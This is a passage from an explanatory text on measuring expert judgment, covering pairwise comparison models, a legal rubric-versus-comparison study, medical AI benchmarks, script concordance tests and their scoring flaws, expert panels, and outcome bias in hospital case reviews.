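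The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory behind side-by-side comparison in 1927. He observed that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. He assumed that a person's impression of an item varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next. The share of raters who prefer A to B then indicates how far apart the two typical values are. If 52% prefer A, the values are close, and if 95% do, they are far apart.

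Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that most researchers now use in 1952. It gives each item a quality score θ and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Writing each item's strength as s = e^θ makes this easier to read: A's chance of winning is sA / (sA + sB). Suppose that raters compare three ethicists' written advice on the same case, with 30 comparisons for each pair:

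| Pair | Result | First item's share |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 to 10 | 0.67 |
| B against C | 20 to 10 | 0.67 |
| A against C | 24 to 6 | 0.80 |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because 4/6 and 2/3 are both 0.67 and 4/5 is 0.80. Taking logarithms and centring them on zero gives quality scores of 0.69, 0 and −0.69. Real results rarely fit exactly, so software finds the strengths that make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Here A won 44 of its 60 comparisons, as strengths of 4, 2 and 1 predict. Raters don't need to compare every pair. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two results would still have implied that A beats C 80% of the time.

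The scores are only relative, because multiplying every strength by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. A licensing body could use the scores to rank the three ethicists, but not to tell whether even the best is good enough to practise. To judge that, it would have to add work of a known standard to the comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. Suppose three experts rank three pieces of advice. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each expert is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. The model gives all three pieces the same score, as it would if the experts could not tell them apart.

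### Rubrics against comparisons in legal work

It is hard to test which method identifies good work more accurately, because each method defines quality in its own way. In law, case outcomes can't settle the question, since a strong brief may lose on bad facts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by producing work whose quality they had set in advance and checking which method recovered the intended order.

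They took 30 tasks from a private collection that Harvey, a legal AI company, had built to resemble work at large law firms. One task was to prepare questions for choosing a jury, and another was to rewrite an indemnity clause in a client's favour. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write 50 "excellent", 50 "good" and 50 "intermediate" answers to each task. Each level applied to six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance.

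The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For a given task, a lawyer saw three answers, one at each level, and either scored each with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
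| Median minutes per evaluation | 1.92 | 4.73 |

The first row overstates the difference that someone relying on one lawyer would see, because the researchers pooled every lawyer's judgments on a task before ranking the three levels. Pooling many judgments that are right slightly more often than wrong can produce an almost perfect ranking. In the second row, which covers individual judgments, lawyers comparing two answers picked the intended one about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing, while rubric scores were barely better than guessing.

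Agreement among the lawyers was also moderate. In 66.2% of cases, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers who had compared the same two levels on the same task. The lawyers were generally reading different versions, so this figure measures agreement about the levels rather than about particular answers.

The rubrics failed mainly because most of their items did not separate the levels. Answers from two different levels received the same points on a given item about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, most items matched one of the six intended qualities, usually completeness. On a completeness item, an answer earns as many points for a bare mention as for a shrewd discussion.

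### How much of the advantage was length

In 99.3% of the pairs, the answer the researchers had intended to be better was also the longer one. A rater who always chose the longer answer would therefore have scored 0.993, so the comparisons could not show whether the lawyers were responding to quality or to length.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answer from each pair and had the model lengthen the weaker one, so that it was now longer than the excellent answer by roughly as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

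To estimate the contribution of length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the part of the preference that goes with length and Q is everything else, then

before = 0.5 + Q + L, and after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0. Length is associated with about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over guessing. With length balanced, the model implies that the lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% achieved with rubric scoring on the full set of pairs. This comparison is only rough because the two figures come from different samples and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

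This may not all be bias. A longer legal memo may cover an exception that the shorter one missed, and rewriting an answer to hit a word count may change its quality in other ways. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share of the advantage that remains after accounting for length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Still, the method looked more than twice as fast as a rubric and far more accurate, and a good deal of both advantages may come from lawyers favouring the longer document.

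The way the researchers created the quality levels also limits the findings. Telling a model to write "intermediate" work lowers all six qualities together, whereas a real junior lawyer might be thorough but unclear. Such instructions may also leave traces of style that a reader can spot without weighing the substance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic, but the seven lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the intended answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Long experience seems unlikely to make lawyers worse at this, so the most experienced readers probably did not share the researchers' idea of excellent work.

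Finally, the experiment tested only one set of rubrics, which Harvey's experts wrote for the tasks, not to detect the differences the researchers had built in. A rubric that graded the quality of the reasoning might have done much better, as the graded checklist for heart ultrasound did.

### The same test with AI raters

Yang and colleagues also gave the task to eight AI raters, and every one of them recovered the intended order more often by comparing answers than by scoring them with the rubric. These are the shares of pairs in the intended order for the lawyers and five of the models:

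| Rater | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

Four of these models beat the lawyers at comparison, but that doesn't show that they judge legal work better. The intended ranking was almost the same as ranking the answers by length, so a model that strongly favoured long answers would do very well. The researchers reversed the lengths only for human raters. The two Claude models may also have done well because they share standards with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote every answer.

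The researchers tested whether the comparison method did better only because all six qualities rose and fell together. They had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs of answers that were strong on some qualities and weaker on others, and comparisons still did better, by 0.58 to 0.45. No lawyers judged these mixed answers.

### What rubrics still do better

A rubric records which criteria the work met, so anyone who doubts the total can inspect it, whereas a preference for one answer over another comes without reasons. In the legal experiment, GPT-5.4 graded poorly with a rubric, and the researchers could see why from the itemised scores. The points it awarded rose from an average of 9.4 for intermediate work to 10.3 for excellent work, but its penalties also rose, from 1.9 to 3.0, and cancelled the gain. To learn what explained the lawyers' preferences, the researchers had to run a new experiment.

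This is one reason evaluations of medical AI rely heavily on rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third below that average. Because the scores can be broken down, the benchmark also showed that models were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information, which a ranking from side-by-side comparisons would have hidden.

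However, splitting an answer into criteria did not remove disagreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by doctors on whether a response met a single criterion. Doctors grading the same item disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Some doctors were stricter than others overall, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in judgments, and 81.8% was explained by neither the doctor nor the criterion. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement. GPT-4.1, which did the automatic grading, agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.

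HealthBench also became outdated quickly. *InclusionMed* (2026), which combines several medical tests into one index, replaced it with its successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), because the original no longer separated current models well. The newer benchmark has 525 harder cases based on what clinicians ask ChatGPT. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric, and the scoring adjusts for length so that a model cannot raise its score simply by writing more.

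Hicks and colleagues also had physicians in the relevant specialty answer every case, with unlimited time and access to the web. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians, outscored them. The 1999 results for family physicians are a reason to interpret this carefully. If the specialists left out points they considered obvious or irrelevant, they would have lost marks on a rubric, and adjusting for length corrects only part of that.

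The breakdown by type of task is more informative than the total. *InclusionMed* reports nearly identical scores for two models on medical understanding, 59.9 for Grok 4.7 and 59.5 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but on safety and ethics Grok 4.7 scored 49.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0. A hospital choosing between them would want to know that, and could read the failed criteria to see what went wrong. Comparing one model's scores across categories is less reliable. The ten leading models had a median of 69.1 on patient communication and 55.5 on clinical decision-making, but the decision-making cases may have been harder or their rubrics stricter.

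Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining the two methods by having raters consult the rubric before they choose between two answers. Raters would see the important considerations but decide for themselves how much each one counts, instead of using fixed points.

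## Scoring against a panel of experts who disagree

A rubric's author decides in advance what each item is worth. In a script concordance test, examiners instead put each question to a reference panel and base the marks on the spread of its answers, so the panel doesn't have to agree. Bernard Charlin and colleagues introduced the test in medical education in 1998, and examiners have since used it in surgery, psychiatry, nursing and medical ethics. "Script" is a term from psychology for the linked knowledge that a practitioner draws on when a case looks familiar.

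### One question, step by step

Each question gives the examinee a short case, a hypothesis and a new fact, and asks how the fact changes the likelihood of the hypothesis. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013), a guide that Charlin co-wrote, uses the example of a 58-year-old woman who has had bouts of vertigo for two weeks. The examinee is considering a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain), learns that she has a history of high blood pressure, and must say how likely that diagnosis is now. Answers range from −2 (ruled out or nearly so) to +2 (certain or nearly so). An answer of 0 means that the fact makes no difference, not that the examinee doesn't know.

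The hypothesis can also be a course of action. Suppose that an ethicist in the ventilator case is thinking of recommending that the team stop, and then learns that the friend in intensive care was dying of advanced dementia. Fifteen experienced ethicists independently say how this affects the recommendation. Nine choose −1, four choose 0 and two choose −2. Each answer earns the number of panellists who chose it, divided by the number who chose the commonest answer:

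| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 0.22 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

An examinee's total score is the credit earned as a percentage of the credit available. Only someone who always picks the panel's most popular answer gets 100%, so an examinee can think like an expert and still fall short. If a group of examinees split exactly as the panel did, they would average 0.75 on this question. The test therefore rewards predicting the most popular view more than holding a defensible one. Measures that compare the whole spread of answers can avoid this problem.

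The test also covers only one step of situated judgment. It supplies both the hypothesis and the new fact, so it can't show whether the ethicist would have thought to ask about the friend. Lubarsky and colleagues describe the test as a measure of how people interpret information, not of clinical reasoning as a whole.

The recommended length is about 25 cases with three questions each, which takes about an hour. Test writers typically discard a quarter of their questions after seeing the answers. They drop questions on which the whole panel agrees, because these are just multiple-choice questions, and questions on which the answers scatter evenly, because these may be ambiguous. This is sensible, but it can also remove the questions on which experts are most divided.

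### Choosing the panel

Gagnon and colleagues found in 2005 that a high-stakes examination needs at least 15 panellists and gains little from more than 20. With fewer than ten, scores may become unreliable.

Even with 15 panelists, the key to a single question can be unstable. If two of the nine ethicists who chose −1 had chosen 0 instead, the credit for 0 would have risen from 0.44 to 0.86. Such chance effects tend to even out over 75 questions, but a bias that the whole panel shares does not.

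In 2011 Gagnon and colleagues tested whether removing deviant panellists improves reliability. They dropped answers more than two points away from the most common one and, separately, panellists whose total scores were unusually low. Neither change made a significant difference when the panel had more than 15 members, so an examiner with a large panel needn't worry much about one careless member. But this doesn't show that the dissenters were wrong. An ethicist who answered +2 to the dementia question may have misread it, or may have thought that a man who had watched a friend become helpless would dread dependence even more.

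Deciding who belongs on the panel is harder, because there is no agreed definition of an expert. Lubarsky and colleagues suggest certification, years of practice or a reputation for sound judgment. They say a panel of sixth-year medical students might be enough for a test of fifth-years. In clinical ethics, a panel that favours directive counsel might give full credit to firm advice that a panel following ASBH's draft standards would mark down.

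### Whether scores rise with experience

If the test measures judgment, experienced doctors should do better than students. *Construct validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2019) compared three groups in Australia on the same 40 questions. The 105 final-year students averaged 64.9%, the 19 junior doctors training in general practice averaged 68.4%, and the 13 experienced general practitioners (GPs) averaged 70.4%. Only the difference between the students and the experienced GPs was statistically significant. Five cohorts of students also improved, from 64.0% in their third year to 68.9% in their fourth.

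The specialists on the panel averaged 79.4%, but part of their lead may come from the scoring method. In *Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test*, Deschênes, Dionne and colleagues (2023) found that 14 experts taking a related test averaged 81.9% when their own answers counted towards the key and 76.2% when they didn't. If the key includes a panellist's own answer, that panellist always earns some credit for it, even when it is a minority view.

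Practice with the format may also matter. At another Australian university, sixth-year students scored lower than fifth-years. The sixth-years had seen fewer questions of this kind, and their test didn't count towards their results.

Scores seem to rise with training, but this is fairly weak evidence about judgment, because medical knowledge and familiarity with what senior colleagues tend to say also grow with training.

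### Why choosing zero pays

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reanalysed a published test and found that someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the examinees who used the scale as intended. Examinees could also have raised their scores greatly by never choosing −2 or +2.

A hypothetical three-question test shows how this can happen. The first question is the dementia question. The second is its mirror image, with nine panellists choosing +1, four choosing 0 and two choosing +2. In the third, the new fact is irrelevant, and most of the panel chooses 0.

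| Examinee | Dementia | Mirror image | Irrelevant fact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 0 every time | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 | 63% |
| Gets every direction right but overstates | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 | 48% |

The second examinee knows which facts matter and in which direction, yet scores lower than someone who may not have read the cases. An answer of 0 is next to both −1 and +1, so it often earns partial credit whichever way the panel leans.

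Deschênes and colleagues describe a related objection that Bland and colleagues raised in 2005. The scoring ignores how far an answer is from the panel's. If every panellist chooses +1, then +2 and −2 both earn nothing, even though +2 differs from the panel's answer only in degree and −2 gets the direction wrong.

Lineberry and colleagues also thought that claims of reliability were premature, because most studies had relied on Cronbach's alpha and ignored the error that comes from differences between panels and between testing days. They concluded that they could not recommend this way of scoring.

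In reviews from 2011 and 2012, supporters of the test had argued that scores rise with expertise and that other scoring methods had shown no significant gains. In their 2014 letter *Script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage maintained that strong inferences about examinees need stronger evidence. Neither of the supporters' points answers the objection about zero, because a test can separate students from GPs and still reward hedging.

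In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (2018), Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, some of the test's leading advocates, calculated what examinees would have scored on three published tests by guessing randomly or by answering 0 throughout. Answering 0 throughout scored at least one standard deviation higher than guessing, but between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average of real examinees. If scores followed a normal curve, someone who answered 0 throughout would beat about a quarter of examinees on the most vulnerable test and between 1% and 2% on the least vulnerable.

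This result is much less alarming than the 2013 one, and the difference suggests the problem depends heavily on the mix of questions. The 2018 paper still calls its findings a significant threat to the test's validity. The two strategies were also crude. A candidate who reads each case properly but avoids the ends of the scale could gain more and would be much harder to detect.

Test writers can reduce the benefit of answering 0 by including fewer questions for which 0 is the most common answer. In one of the three datasets, when such questions were cut to below 10% of the test, answering 0 to every question scored two standard deviations below the real average. But good practitioners have to recognise irrelevant facts, and a test with hardly any irrelevant facts would no longer measure that skill.

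The judgment concordance test, a variant for professional and ethical behaviour, removes the midpoint from the rating scale. In an example from Deschênes and colleagues, a physiotherapist in New Brunswick has been treating a patient in French and gives her an exercise sheet in French. The patient then asks for it in English so that her husband can help her. Examinees rate the physiotherapist's action on a four-point scale from very relevant to irrelevant. Even without a midpoint, they may still score higher by avoiding the extremes.

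### Right answers for the right reasons

An answer of −1 doesn't show why the examinee chose it. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 medical students write down their reasoning before they answered. The reasoning matched the experts' for 99.6% of answers that earned full credit and 99.4% of those that earned partial credit. Faulty reasoning led to 99.0% of the answers that earned no credit.

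Such high figures call for some caution. One of the researchers judged the students' explanations against the panel's, and the team had already rewritten or dropped questions on which the panel was inconsistent. The panellists also taught these students, who may have learned to reason like their teachers. Having to explain an answer first probably also discourages careless or strategic answers.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Power and colleagues had found more mixed results among doctors training in paediatrics. Some reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, some reasoned soundly but chose an answer that scored poorly, and some misunderstood the question. Critics of the scoring would predict that some doctors would reason soundly and still score poorly.

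### Three ways to form a panel's standard

The script concordance test collects answers independently and keeps the minority views. Many panels instead have to produce a single standard, which they can do by averaging independent answers, using the Delphi method or holding an open discussion.

Averaging experts' independent answers takes little effort and prevents them from pressuring one another, but it doesn't remove errors they share. For many years cardiologists avoided beta-blockers in patients with heart failure because the drugs can weaken the heartbeat. Trials later showed that some of them prolong these patients' lives. If twenty cardiologists had answered independently before the trials, their average would have been a stable standard, but the better answer would have been scored as wrong. An average also hides any disagreement within the panel.

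The Delphi method tries to bring experts together without letting them influence one another through rank or personality. A coordinator collects anonymous ratings, shows the panel the group's answers, often with reasons, and asks everyone to rate again. The rounds continue until the ratings are close enough or the coordinator stops. Anonymity protects a junior member with an unpopular view, but the process can force a consensus. Some panellists move towards the middle because a colleague's argument persuaded them and others because they are tired of being asked, and the final ratings can't be used to tell them apart.

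The definition of agreement can hide dissent too. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi studies?* describes a pathology panel of 24 experts who agreed on 141 of 180 questions. A question counted as agreed if the middle half of the ratings fell within one point. By that rule, five experts could have given the lowest possible rating without affecting the result, as long as the other 19 gave one of two neighbouring scores. (Language models are a doubtful substitute for such panels: İyigün, Dünki and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, found that models don't reliably tell agreed items from contested ones.)

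Open deliberation can correct oversights that the other two methods may miss. If one ethicist points out that the man's remark about wanting every chance came before a minor operation, everyone who overlooked this can reconsider. But senior members may dominate. A nurse who has spent three weeks at the bedside may say nothing once the head of intensive care has given an opinion. Agreement within a group also doesn't guarantee agreement between groups, as Schutz and Moss found with teachers' portfolios.

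For situated judgment, it seems best to record each expert's independent answer before any discussion. Discussion can then correct mistakes of fact, and the first answers still show how divided the experts were. Neither step helps if the organiser invited only people who think alike.

### Language models take the test

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, February 2025) turned script concordance into a benchmark for AI. The team assembled 750 questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared four language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). GPT-4o scored highest among the models, at 63.6%. The models matched or beat students on several of the examinations but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

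The version published in *NEJM AI* later that year covered ten models, some of them newer. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives scores of 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o, 58.2% for o1-preview, 55.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The scores are also better than they may look, because experts don't get 100% either. Deschênes and colleagues cite a review in which expert panels typically averaged about 77%.

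McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models were strikingly overconfident. Models trained to reason at length chose −2 and +2 too often, and models failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing. But Lineberry and colleagues had shown that extreme answers earn less on this test. A model that got every direction right but overstated the size of each effect would score badly, like the second examinee in the three-question example.

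The low scores alone therefore can't establish overconfidence. How often models and panels chose −2 or +2 is better evidence, because counting those answers doesn't require the scoring key. The pattern could still partly reflect how a model interprets the scale's labels. A model that chooses +2 where the panel chose +1 may agree with the panel but interpret the labels differently. That can't explain a +2 where the panel chose 0, because the model has then rated an irrelevant fact as nearly decisive.

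*Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (ICT&health, 2025) provides some evidence of this second kind of error. It reports that the models struggled particularly with red herrings and often justified them with confident but incorrect reasoning. So the models probably were overconfident, though the scoring likely exaggerated the effect. Separate results for questions on which the panel chose 0 and questions on which it chose −1 or +1 would show by how much.

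### Later runs

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included the 750 questions in a collection of 30 medical benchmarks and tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its main ranking pools results across many different tests, so a model's rank is weak evidence of how well it handles script concordance.

A newer test, *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), avoids part of the scoring problem. It uses 194 cases built from real emergency department notes. The model receives new facts one at a time and, after each, updates several competing diagnoses on the scale from −2 to +2. Two emergency physicians answered independently, and a third settled their disagreements to produce the key. The paper's 2026 revision includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

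The researchers scored the updates with weighted kappa, which penalizes small misses less than large ones. Someone who hedged by answering 0 every time would get a kappa of zero. The best models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, so hedging can't explain their results. One drawback is that this method replaces the panel's range of answers with a single answer. The two physicians gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time, and some of their disagreement may have been legitimate.

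The models also differed in how often they revised their judgments. Claude 4.5 Thinking made 737 non-zero updates and GPT-5.2 Thinking made only 323, although both are reasoning models. Overuse of strong answers may therefore depend more on how a company trains a particular model than on whether it reasons at length.

On the final ranking of diagnoses, the best model's correlation with the agreed key was 0.63, while the two physicians' correlation with each other was 0.77. The models did much better when the researchers showed them a physician's explanation of what each new fact meant. GPT-5.2's kappa for its updates rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models had the medical knowledge but weighed the evidence poorly, though they concede that the explanations may simply have pointed the models to the right diagnosis.

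### A model that outperformed physicians

In 2026, *Science* published a study by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues in which an AI model outperformed physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, including real emergency cases. The model was o1-preview, as Narang notes in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* The same model had scored 58.2% on the script concordance questions, below senior residents and attending physicians.

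One of the tasks used 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Counting near misses as correct raises the first figure to 97.9%.

The two results are compatible. A published case has a known diagnosis, so it can be scored against a key even when the diagnosis is hard to find. In a script concordance test, the test-taker judges how far one fact should change an opinion, and experts differ on that. A model could be excellent at finding the diagnosis and poor at judging how much each clue matters. It could also be good at both but lose marks on script concordance because it states its judgments too strongly. The *Science* study doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that the script concordance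 scores are not a general measure of the model's clinical reasoning.

Mehandru and colleagues report that when two physicians scored lists of possible diagnoses for real emergency cases, they gave the same score only 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

The stage of the case also matters. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that models were good at naming the final diagnosis once the information was complete but did poorly at the start, when little was known. Much situated judgment happens at that early stage. Real records are also messier than published cases. When Mehandru and colleagues gave models the notes of emergency patients, the best one matched the recorded diagnosis code 39.9% of the time. Matching an exact code is a strict test, but the same model was right in only 45.1% of cases when choosing from 530 broader categories of illness.

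## Reviewing decisions after the outcome is known

A script concordance question ends at the moment of decision, so its scorers don't know what happened to the patient. Hospitals mostly examine decisions later, when reviewers know whether the patient recovered or died.

### How hospitals review a case

The best-known method is the morbidity and mortality conference. Doctors in a department meet regularly, one of them presents a death or complication, and the others discuss what they would have done differently. The meeting is mainly for teaching, and the department picks cases because something went wrong.

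In a case-note review, a doctor who didn't treat the patient reads the record afterwards. In an explicit review, the reader checks the record against fixed criteria, such as whether the patient received antibiotics within an hour. In an implicit review, the reader judges without fixed criteria whether the care was good enough. A structured review falls between the two, as the reader uses their own judgment to answer set questions. For example, readers in England's Structured Judgement Review score each phase of care from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) and write down their reasons.

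Implicit review suits situated judgment because the reviewer can give a doctor credit for departing from a protocol for a good reason. However, the result depends heavily on who the reviewer is.

### How far reviewers agree

*The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care* (Goldman, 1992) reviewed published studies in which doctors judged other doctors' care, and found that the reviewing doctors agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality later supported a study of nurses and physicians who read the same records. Its summary, *Health Care Quality*, describes their agreement as fair to moderate on complications and only a little better than chance on quality of care.

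In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps, and their agreement was highly statistically significant (P < 0.0001). This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the test only rules out agreement by pure chance, and with that many ratings even weak agreement can be significant.

Weak agreement matters even more when reviews are combined into a national statistic. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 hospital patients a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* re-examined the studies behind that figure and found that nobody had formally assessed how reliable the judgments about preventability were.

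In a 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer, 14 trained internists did 383 structured implicit reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, excluding terminally ill patients who had received only comfort care. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reported at the time that the reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. With two reviewers per death, the reliability of the ratings was 0.34. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.2 for a single reviewer, and a hospital would need about 16 reviewers per death to reach 0.8.

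Disagreement on this scale can inflate the count of preventable deaths as well as make it less precise. Suppose a hospital has one reviewer assess each of 100 deaths, and six are judged preventable. The hospital may have had six deaths that nearly every reviewer would call preventable. Or it may have had none, and each death had a 6% chance of being assigned to a reviewer who would call it preventable. One review per death can't distinguish these cases. If three reviewers assess every death and the majority decides, the count stays at six in the first case but falls to about one in the second.

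Hayward and Hofer's data showed some of this second pattern. Their reviewers also estimated each patient's chance of leaving hospital alive under optimal care. These estimates averaged 6.0%, but most were very low and a few high ones pulled up the average. The figure fell to 0.5% when Hayward and Hofer adjusted for that skew and for variation between reviewers, and counted only patients who would have lived at least three months in good cognitive health. Part of this twelvefold drop comes from the stricter definition of a preventable death, so the drop overstates the effect of disagreement alone.

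A critic writing in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) newsletter in 2001 objected that the publicity over the 98,000 figure may have made the reviewers want to show that things were not so bad. The critic also noted that the reviewers' 6%, before the adjustments, was close to the 8% in the earlier New York study behind that figure. The first point is fair, though hard to check. The second is weaker than it looks, because two groups of reviewers can report the same percentage while disagreeing about which deaths to count.

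### The same care with a different ending

A second reviewer reveals disagreement but not a bias that both reviewers share. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) looked for such a bias in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*. They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had led to temporary or permanent injury. They then wrote a second version of each case, changing only the injury: a plausible permanent injury replaced a temporary one, or the reverse.

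The researchers randomly divided the original cases and their twins into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, each reviewer saw only one version of any case, and none knew the purpose of the study. The reviewers used their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

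The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. A 31-point drop can reverse a majority verdict, for example by lowering approval from 65% to 34%.

Outcome bias may make reviewers look more reliable. APSF describes a companion study in which pairs of reviewers read the same malpractice claims. Their agreement was fair to good overall but only slight for claims involving temporary injuries. A severe injury may push both reviewers towards the same harsh rating, so they agree without having judged the care in the same way.

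In earlier experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), participants rated decisions about medical matters and gambles, and understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. Participants who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, even though they had counted them in their ratings. These findings largely exclude a defence that a reviewer could offer for the harsher ratings, which is that a case summary always leaves things out and a permanent injury might suggest that the anaesthetist did something worse than the summary mentions.

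Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Suppose the man on the ventilator dies of a complication that had a one-in-ten chance. A reviewer who now thinks the team should have expected it has hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts that the risk was one in ten and worth taking, but still rates the team lower because he died, has outcome bias. A reviewer can have both, and correcting the estimate of risk removes only the hindsight bias.

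### What reduces the bias

The simplest remedy is to hide the outcome. A hospital can give reviewers only the record up to the moment of decision. That is difficult when a death is the reason for the review, and later notes often reveal the outcome. Cutting the record short can also hide useful evidence, such as a post-mortem finding that sends a reviewer back to a scan everyone had misread. Reviewers could instead write down a rating based on the shortened record, then read the rest. Caplan and colleagues didn't test either approach. They swapped one outcome for another, so they showed that the severity of the outcome affects reviewers, but not how reviewers would have rated the care without knowing the outcome.

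Adding independent reviewers has better support, but only as a way to reduce random error, since every reviewer knows the outcome. Letting reviewers discuss a case helps less than it seems to. In one experiment, pairs of physicians judged whether medical care had caused an abnormal laboratory result, discussed their differences and then rated the record again. Reliability within pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.71, but reliability between pairs rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. Schutz and Moss found the same pattern with teachers' portfolios.

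Many review forms ask what the doctor could have known at the time. This is the right question, but asking it may not be enough. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a historical episode had ended and asked them to estimate the likelihood of that ending as if they didn't know it. They still gave it a higher probability than people who hadn't been told. Baron and Hershey's participants were also influenced by outcomes they believed they should disregard. Neither experiment involved doctors reviewing records, and a reviewer who has to list the facts available at each point may do better than one who only tries to forget the outcome.

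A hospital can also review randomly chosen cases as well as those that ended badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors make 1,000 similar decisions, 50 of them poor, and that a patient's risk of death is 2% after a sound decision and 10% after a poor one. Nineteen patients will die after sound decisions and five after poor ones. If the hospital reviews only the deaths, it will miss 45 of the 50 poor decisions, and 19 of the 24 files it reads will describe sound decisions. A random sample of 24 files would contain only about one poor decision, so it is a worse way to find mistakes. But random sampling lets the hospital estimate how common mistakes are and check whether a supposed error is just as frequent among patients who survived.

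Rubin (1992) found that screening by a US peer review organisation, which checked hospital care for the government, was only slightly better than random sampling at picking out poor care. Rubin compared the organisation's decisions with a separate study's judgments of the same records. The organisation correctly passed 95% of the acceptable records but caught only 11% of the substandard ones. Its initial screen let through 67% of the substandard records, and its later stages cleared another 22%. The separate study's judgments were imperfect too, but they would have to be very wrong for the organisation's true detection rate to be high.

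### Replaying a decision with different facts

Caplan and colleagues could change the outcome they showed reviewers, but nobody can have an anaesthetist face the original decision again with different information. Researchers can do something close to this with an AI model.

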